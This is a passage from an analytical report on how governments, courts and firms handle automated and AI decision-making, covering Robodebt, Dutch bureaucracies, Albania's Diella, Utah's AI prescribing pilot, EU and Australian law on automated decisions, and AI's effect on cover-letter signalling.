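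The system-level stage began around 1996, when the agency began redesigning its systems so that students could enter their own details and the computer could fetch income data from the tax authorities. This made the typists unnecessary. The remaining discretion belonged to the designers, lawyers and IT experts who turned the law into software. They had to decide what vague terms meant and which records to combine. For example, an administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. That interpretation applied to every student the rules covered, whereas a caseworker's misreading would have affected only that caseworker's own cases.

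### Dutch speeding fines

Until 1990, the Netherlands punished speeding under criminal law. The police officer could let the driver off with a warning, the prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could decide any case that remained. The government then moved traffic offences into administrative law and built a central computer system. Now a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a collection agency's computer issues the fine. A person considers the circumstances only if the driver appeals, which Bovens and Zouridis say is rare.

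A driver who goes 15 km/h over the limit gets the same fine whatever the reason. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law did not allow this. Legislators removed some of the discretion themselves. Because the law and the computer system changed together, we can't tell from this case how much discretion either would have removed alone.

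The new systems had advantages. Bovens and Zouridis write that a computer "will not look out the window to check whether you have come by car". It also won't reduce a girl's grant because she can sew, unless a designer programs it to. They cite research which found that decisions followed the law much better when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily, an example of automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three at applying the law correctly.

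A system that applies the rules perfectly can treat people unjustly if the rules didn't anticipate their circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses for such cases. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens can check them, and parliaments to review how designers turn laws into software.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of routine cases, and evidence from two agencies is too little to conclude that all bureaucracies will go the same way. They expect the change mainly where the law already has an "if this, then that" structure, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. In a later chapter, Zouridis et al. write that the 2002 article presented the system-level bureaucracy as the "tentative result" of a transformation.

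### Robodebt's averaging rule

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme checked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply better information, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

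Staff used to investigate mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records before claiming that anyone owed money. Robodebt removed most of that checking and left recipients to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Suppose someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and receives benefits for the next 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Their income for the year is A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The scheme would therefore treat them as having earned A$750 in every fortnight on benefits.

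The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$750 a fortnight would reduce it by A$300. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would demand A$3,900 from someone who had reported everything correctly and received what the law allowed.

Averaging also understates what the person earned while working, but this doesn't cancel the error, because they received no benefits in those fortnights. Even someone who stayed on the benefit system all year would end up with a false debt of A$1,300. They would correctly receive nothing while working and A$500 a fortnight afterwards, or A$6,500 in total, but the averaged figures would entitle them to only A$200 in each of the 26 fortnights, or A$5,200.

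Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission on the scheme, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have uneven incomes. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because it doesn't coincide with the academic year. The errors therefore mostly affected people with irregular work, who were also likely to need benefits.

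Robodebt did not require AI. Its rule was a division followed by a benefit formula. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but the computer repeated it on a scale that clerks could not have managed. The program was still a participant, in the sense used here, when it raised a debt that nobody had checked, so Robodebt is good evidence that a machine can have serious effects without being intelligent.

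### Warnings that changed single cases

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,300 each (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The Royal Commission later found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. It concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

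Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way might not be lawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging.

The tribunal's decisions had little effect on Robodebt because each one concerned a single person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, and when the government lost, it could avoid the risk of a public defeat by not appealing to a higher level. Even when someone won, the program kept averaging everyone else's income. A caseworker who kept losing would probably have begun to doubt the method, but changing the program required someone to notice the pattern across cases and have the authority to change the rule. The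 officials who had that authority kept the scheme running.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". Human review therefore existed throughout Robodebt, but mostly after the event and for people who knew how to ask for it.

### Albania's AI minister

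Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of the cabinet. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama promised to move decisions on tenders, the competitions for public contracts, from the ministries to Diella.

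Little of this had happened a year later. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished the technical specifications. An IT expert told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence of Diella making decisions by itself. When Diella was appointed, an analyst in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* had said that officials sign the final decisions on contracts and that Diella would probably deal more with paperwork.

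Diella doesn't have formal authority either. The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, so BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM* called the appointment symbolic. The presidential decrees on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, but the Constitutional Court rejected their request in October 2026. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court reasoned that Diella is a platform for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. An official who holds a power by law remains responsible for how they use it, even through an AI system.

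24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a real person who can take political and legal responsibility, and that presenting a program as a minister is more than a question of image. They have a point, because people who believe Diella awards the contracts may not know which official to blame for a bad one.

The ruling establishes who must answer for a contract, but it can't determine who will choose the winner in practice. If Diella eventually scores the bids, officials who sign whatever it recommends will be in the same position as the loan officer who always follows the score. The people who decide how Diella scores bids would then have much of the discretion, as the Dutch designers did.

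Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations remain unproven, and El País found no indication that anyone had used Diella for the alleged scheme. But they show the weakness in the argument that a machine will end corruption because it can't take a bribe, since a bidder could instead bribe the people who write the machine's criteria.

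Rama has since moved somewhat towards more checking. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that he announced a second AI system for procurement and said losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year. Although Diella is very well known, it has not yet been shown to have power over any contract. Robodebt raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people without using AI.

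### A vote on a Kazakh board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in October 2025 that it had made an AI system called SKAI a voting member of its board. The fund owns large stakes in the country's main state companies, so its board makes important decisions. On paper, SKAI has more authority than Diella, because Albania's government never gave Diella a vote.

How much a single vote matters depends on how the other members vote. On a board of eight people and one machine that decides by simple majority, the machine's vote changes the result only when the people split four to four. If the people nearly always agree before the meeting, as many boards do, the machine could vote for years without changing a decision.

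SKAI might have more influence before the vote. Directors who read its analysis of an investment could change their minds, and the voting record would show only that everybody agreed. The human directors would still have to answer for the decision, because nobody can sue or dismiss a program for a bad investment.

The announcement establishes that SKAI has a vote but does not include its voting record. One would need the minutes to find out how often SKAI voted against the majority, how often its vote was decisive, and whether directors changed their positions after reading its advice.

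### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has given a machine a narrower power with clearer limits. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

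Human review decreases as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, so the program can only recommend. For the next 400, the physician reviews the program's decisions after it has made them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample, and most patients will get a prescription that no doctor ever sees.

The Dutch grants agency went through a similar change over about 30 years, and Bovens and Zouridis found that nobody ever explicitly debated whether it was desirable. Utah set out the steps in advance, which at least allows people to object to them.

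Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose one prescription in 100 is unsuitable and the physician recognises every unsuitable one. The chance of seeing none is 37% in the first 100 patients, but less than 1% in the first 500. If only one in 1,000 is unsuitable, there is a 61% chance that the physician will see none in the first 500, and the pilot will reach its lightest stage of review with an apparently perfect record.

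The weekly sample may take a long time to find such a mistake. If the program wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them unsuitable, and the physician checked 50 at random, each week's sample would have a 5% chance of including the unsuitable one. The physician would need 14 weeks to have a better than even chance of finding one. That delay may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes with them should be minor and easy to correct, but this is a poor reason to use the same sample size for more dangerous drugs.

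The pilot is also too new to show whether patients do well. Even a good safety record wouldn't show whether the program prescribes better or worse than doctors. To find out, Utah would need to compare it with physicians who treated similar patients, or have physicians prescribe for the same patients without seeing the program's choice.

### Why failures leave better records

A single case can show that something is possible and how it happens. The court's ruling on Dutch travel expenses shows that designers can change what students receive without handling an application. The Robodebt tribunal decisions show how an agency can repeatedly lose individual cases and still keep its rule. But neither case shows how often these things happen. Bovens and Zouridis chose their two agencies to illustrate the change, so we can't use them to estimate what share of agencies have gone through it.

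The well-known cases are unusual. People harmed by a bad decision have reasons to sue and to talk to journalists, and courts and commissions can force an agency to hand over its records. The Robodebt inquiry received over 958,000 documents from the government and held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Nobody has a comparable reason to examine a system that works well, such as one that issues correct speeding fines.

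Successes do get publicity, but much of it comes from the people responsible for the project. DW reports that in February 2026 Diella won an international award for government innovation from a field of more than 1,500 submissions. Seven months later, the head of procurement said that Diella's work on tenders was still in development. Such an award is much weaker evidence of success than the Robodebt inquiry is of failure.

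Some failures also leave no record, as when a student is wrongly refused a grant and accepts the decision, so it doesn't follow that automated systems are generally better than the famous cases suggest. To estimate how common failure is, an audit office could list every automated scheme a government runs, pick some at random, and check a sample of decisions from each, including ones nobody complained about.

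## Laws and court rulings that assume a human decision-maker

An Australian statute lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel a late payer's interest if "the Commissioner is satisfied" that special circumstances make this fair. Legislators did not need to specify that the decision-maker must have a mind, because nothing without one could be satisfied. Such assumptions are common in law. They are good evidence of how institutions expected to make decisions, but weaker evidence of how they decide now. An assumption may go unnoticed for decades, until a machine makes the decision instead and someone sues.

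### A tax letter without a decision

In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and Pintarich discussed the debt with the official handling the request. He then received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115, which included "an estimated general interest charge". A bank lent him the money based on the letter, and he paid on time. In 2016 the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

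In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a tax official had produced by typing some details into a computer template. The official had never read the letter. He hadn't meant it to mention interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no power to cancel so much. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that a lump sum would settle the whole debt, including interest. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich because nobody had reached a conclusion to cancel the interest. They held that such a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter met only the second requirement.

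The ruling makes some sense, because if a letter were enough by itself, a faulty template could cancel millions in interest that the law required people to pay. The majority admitted the result might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen very often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether sending the letter was part of the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. In his view, the letter met both conditions. Kerr argued that an agency that makes a decision by mistake can use the legal procedures for correcting or setting aside decisions, and shouldn't be able to claim later that it never made one.

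Kerr's test is better for a mixed network. Under the majority's test, whether people can rely on an agency's letter depends on what an official was thinking, which they can't know. Taken to its limit, the test would also mean that a fully automated agency made no decisions. The majority didn't go that far. They accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, and both sides had agreed that cancelling the interest required a decision. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the ruling stands.

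### A state of mind by statute

Parliament can avoid the problem by declaring that a program's output counts as an official's decision. By 2024, Australian acts contained 46 such provisions (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, 2026). According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, an automated system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an act, and the act should also name, by position or title, a person who has ultimate responsibility.

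A 2026 law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled Australians, goes further than the earlier provisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how computer programs may act even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme first authorises the program in writing, then issues an instrument that lists circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. If a case fits the list, the program can decide it, and the decision counts as the chief executive's own. If the case doesn't fit, or if the circumstances aren't objective enough for a program to identify, it goes to a person.

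The department's example is a claim for a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The chief executive formed a state of mind beforehand about this type of claim, and the program, which forms none of its own, applies it to people the chief executive has never heard of. Cigna defends its batches of denials in much the same way. The official in Pintarich's case had at least thought about him individually.

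Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, told a Senate committee that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed discretion to be automated. They recommended banning such automation unless the result clearly benefits the person affected. The department's example would pass that test, but the instrument can also list circumstances in which a decision must always go against the person. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* (2026), by the scheme provider Plan Partners, lists human review of automated decisions among the Senate's amendments. Such review might answer part of the criticism.

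Australia has no general law on automated decisions by government, although in 2023 the Robodebt inquiry recommended considering one. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework. In September 2026 an independent MP introduced a bill to create a mandatory framework (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)), but a press report on her website says the government is unlikely to support it (Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026)).

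From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to programs, as Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains. The same applies to significant decisions to which a program contributes substantially and directly. A bank whose officer always follows a program's score would therefore have to disclose this kind of decision, even if it insists that the officer decides.

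### The right to a human decision in Europe

European law is based on a different assumption, that a person should be available to step in. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

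In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed much of a large apparent loophole created by the word "solely" in Article 22. The word seemed to let a lender have a program do all the work, add an officer's signature and claim that the article didn't apply.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court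 also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

The court reached this result in two steps. It first relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies this finding as the reason the score counted as a decision. The court then considered the protection of applicants, who are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, applicants could have asked the bank for this information, but the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it would have had no duty to explain.

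The ruling comes close to making real authority a legal test. Awkwardly, it also makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers behave, because the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it blindly and only advice when another treats it as one fact among ten. SCHUFA would need to know how far each lender relies on its scores, and a high rate of agreement between the scores and the lender's decisions wouldn't be enough to show that.

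A second ruling, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), dealt with what counts as an adequate explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not meet this standard, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

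An explanation of that kind can show an applicant what to dispute. The baker, for example, might learn that the score would have been 640 without a bankruptcy that belongs to another firm with a similar name. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so a baker who trades through a limited company may have no right to such an explanation of the company's score.

### Loosened and delayed rules

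Both rulings still apply in December 2026, and so does Article 22 in its original form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then have refused applicants automatically with much less legal risk.

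A draft of the first compromise between member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) describes several amendments to the GDPR in that position but none to Article 22. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times), so the change could still return.

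The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

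The baker, who asked for a loan in pounds, would come under the British rules if the business isn't a company. The bank could refuse the loan without human review, and a person would have to step in only if the baker asked. But the British act defines a solely automated decision more precisely than Article 22 does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so an officer's unthinking signature should not be enough to escape the rules. Courts have not yet settled how much involvement counts as meaningful.

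Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which suggests that the article's drafters didn't expect a person's mere presence to be enough.

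This duty doesn't apply to lenders yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems (Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)) and adopted the change in June. The rules for uses such as credit and employment now start in December 2027.

Some public bodies have removed people's power to override an automated decision. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool assigns older people a funding level for home care, based on information that human assessors collect. The assessors can't override the tool, even when someone whose health has deteriorated receives a lower level of support. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. iTnews reports that by July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement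 instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not.

### Contracts that no one read

Commercial lawyers dealt with automated decisions earlier than most and were less troubled by them. Their main concern was that a deal should bind somebody. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two programs, or "electronic agents", can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract.

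An electronic agent here is a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. This report counts it as a participant, but the act's official comments call it a tool. They say that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The comments use "tool" to settle who is bound, which is a separate question from who made the selection. They also say that AI might produce programs able to rewrite their own instructions, and leave courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

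Attribution gets harder when a case depends on what a party knew. Singapore's highest court decided *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a computer program. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine's staff cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. B2C2's programmer had set the program to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each when market data was too thin, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system, which was automatically closing other customers' positions, bought from B2C2 at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

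Singapore's law lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew of the mistake. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so four of the five judges looked at what the programmer had known between writing the program and the trades. They considered this appropriate because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had chosen the price as a precaution and hadn't known that anyone would trade at it by mistake. The court therefore let the trades stand and held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

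The fifth judge, Lord Mance, thought it unrealistic to look for a person's state of mind at the moment of a trade that programs had made on their own. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Anyone who saw a price 250 times too high would have known at once that something had gone wrong, so Lord Mance would have let the reversal stand.

The majority's method suits a scorecard or a fixed trading rule. It would give strange results for an AI agent that works out its own way to reach a goal, because the programmer may have known nothing about what the agent would do. A company could benefit from its agent's sharp practice because nobody there had understood it. The trial judge recognised that the law might have to develop differently for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. Lord Mance's test would be easier to extend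 to such computers, since it doesn't require anyone to have known anything in advance.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly answered that passengers could claim the reduction after booking, and Air Canada then refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and awarded about C$650 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of how attributing a chatbot's statements to the company protects customers, who couldn't collect damages from the chatbot itself.

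In July 2024 the United Nations' commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Like the American act, it recognises contracts that no person has reviewed. The parties can agree on who a system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

The model law also offers an optional rule for unexpected actions by a program. Suppose the baker's ordering program buys 50 tonnes of flour from a mill instead of 500 kilograms. The order is the baker's, but the mill can't rely on it if the baker could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew or should have known that the baker didn't. A mill that has sold the bakery half a tonne every month for years would probably lose. If the mill also used a program, someone would still have to decide what the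 mill should have known, as the judges in Singapore did. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

### Directors, inventors and authors

Other laws reserve certain positions for people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. Britain allows one company to be a director of another but requires at least one director who is a natural person. Courts can order directors to pay for breaking their duties to the company, ban them from running companies or, for some offences, send them to prison, but these penalties would not work on a program.

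A Delaware company therefore couldn't give an AI system the vote that Samruk-Kazyna gave SKAI. But its directors could ask a system for advice on every question and always follow it. They would keep their formal authority and liability but might lose real authority. A rule about who may hold an office can't prevent that, although personal liability gives directors a reason to check the advice.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested the assumption more directly in disputes over patents and copyright. He applied for patents around the world on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that the word "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. South Africa granted the patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine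 applications in any depth, so the grant is weak evidence that anyone there had considered whether an AI can be an inventor.

The British judges added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Applicants can therefore still use machines to invent, as long as they don't name one as the inventor. This gives them a strong incentive to overstate the human share of the work, which makes the patent register a poor record of who or what had the idea. The best argument for the rule is that patents exist to encourage people to invent, and a program doesn't need that encouragement.

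Thaler also tried to register a picture in the United States with a machine as its only author. In 2025 an appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges pointed to parts of the act that make no sense for a machine. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and passes to the author's widow or widower and children. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Britain's 1988 copyright act instead attributed a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements for it.

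Three American states have gone beyond rules for particular offices and passed laws against treating AI as a legal person: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). The laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment, and they followed campaigns elsewhere to give rivers and lakes legal rights. An AI-specific bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

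These laws are a different kind of evidence from the old statutes. The drafters of the tax law took a human mind for granted without saying so, but Idaho's legislators would hardly have written that assumption down if they had thought it was safe.

### Three legal remedies

Attributing a machine's acts to a person or company has the best record of the three approaches. No one has to decide whether a program has intentions, and the injured party has someone who can pay. The loss falls on whoever chose to use the machine, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. Companies can't avoid liability by automating, as the ruling against Air Canada showed.

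But attributing a decision to someone legally responsible for it doesn't ensure that anyone made it well. The head of Australia's disability agency may be legally responsible for thousands of decisions a day and know nothing about any of them. Attribution can also burden small users. If a fault in an AI model causes the baker's agent to order too much flour, the baker pays first, although only the developer could have prevented the error. The baker might recover the money under the software contract, but developers usually write those contracts to limit their own liability.

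Of these remedies, only required human review can give an applicant a new decision. A person can notice that the bankruptcy belongs to someone else, or that the rule makes no sense in this case. A right to compensation is a poor substitute for a loan that would have saved the bakery. The objections to required review are mainly practical. The studies of reviewers found that people often miss a machine's errors and sometimes reject its good advice. If the rule is badly drafted, a bank can also comply by hiring someone to sign off on decisions without examining them. Review on request costs less than reviewing every decision, but it helps only applicants who know they can ask.

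The SCHUFA ruling and the British phrase "meaningful human involvement" are attempts to stop a decision from counting as human just because a person signed it. Both would work better if regulators also tested reviewers by planting errors in the cases they review, because a court that examines a single refusal can rarely tell whether the officer thought about it.

The third remedy is to give machines legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed it. Supporters can point out that the law already treats companies as persons for convenience, and that a claimant can have a court seize and sell a ship without first finding its owner. The law could similarly require an AI agent to hold insurance or a fund, from which victims could collect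 without proving which of its developers, suppliers and users was at fault.

But the fund might be far too small. An owner could put a risky agent in charge of a business and give the agent a fund of only £1,000, which its victims would have to share. Owners can already abuse companies this way, but courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable, and its directors can go to prison. Compulsory insurance would solve most of the payment problem, as it does for cars, without making the machine a legal person.

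Machines might get something like legal personhood even where the law denies it to them. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some states' laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's choices, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers reply that many states would dissolve a company with no members. If the scheme worked, the company would be the legal person and the program would control it, so a law like Idaho's, which denies personhood only to the AI, might not apply.

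A separate legal status would be most useful for an agent with no identifiable owner, such as one that goes on trading after the person who launched it has died or disappeared. Attributing the agent's actions to a person would then give its victims nobody to sue. But they would mostly need a court that could freeze the agent's accounts and shut it down, and a legislature could grant courts those powers without giving the agent any rights.

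## Institutions that relied on the cost of human effort

A bank benefits when a loan application takes an evening to write, because people who aren't serious about borrowing won't bother, though no law requires it to take that long. Journals, employers and regulators have also relied on effort to limit how many submissions they receive and to show which senders are serious. Few had a rule that a person must do the writing, because nothing else could. AI can now write many of the same documents in a minute.

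Suppose a successful submission is worth 100 to the sender, and preparing one takes effort the sender values at 10. It is worth sending only if its chance of success is above 10%. If AI reduces the effort to 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.5%. Senders who notice the change then have reason to send submissions they would once have held back, even if they are as honest as before.

The institution pays to review the extra submissions. If each review costs $5 and 20 of 100 submissions are good, it spends $500, or $25 per good submission. If submissions rise to 400 and only the same 20 are good, it spends $2,000, or $100 per good submission.

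Competition eventually discourages people from submitting, but only after submissions have multiplied many times over. If there are 20 places, each worth 100 units of effort to a sender, and every submission has an equal chance, senders who need 10 units of effort per submission will stop at 200 submissions, when the chance has fallen to 10%. If each submission takes 0.5 units, they can keep going until there are 4,000.

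Effort can also convey information. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a task that takes effort can signal quality if better candidates can do it with less effort. A loan applicant who knows the bakery trade may need one evening to write a convincing business plan, while one who has never run a bakery may need a week. If AI writes both plans in a minute, the bank can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart.

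### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how well each cover letter fitted the job.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, tailoring a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once AI writing tools were common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted success. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

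Because other things may have changed on the site over those years, Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. These are estimates of the effect of losing the signal completely, not measurements of what happened on the site.

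*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the same site, which in April 2023 gave some paying members a button that wrote a tailored letter for them. Over the next five months, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the button, so people who still wrote their own probably lost much of their advantage, although some of them may have been using ChatGPT.

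Employers relied more on applicants' work history on the site, and the correlation between that history and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring or wages, so the simulated 5% fall seems better treated as a risk than as a forecast. But five months may be too short for employers and workers to adjust fully.

### Two papers a month

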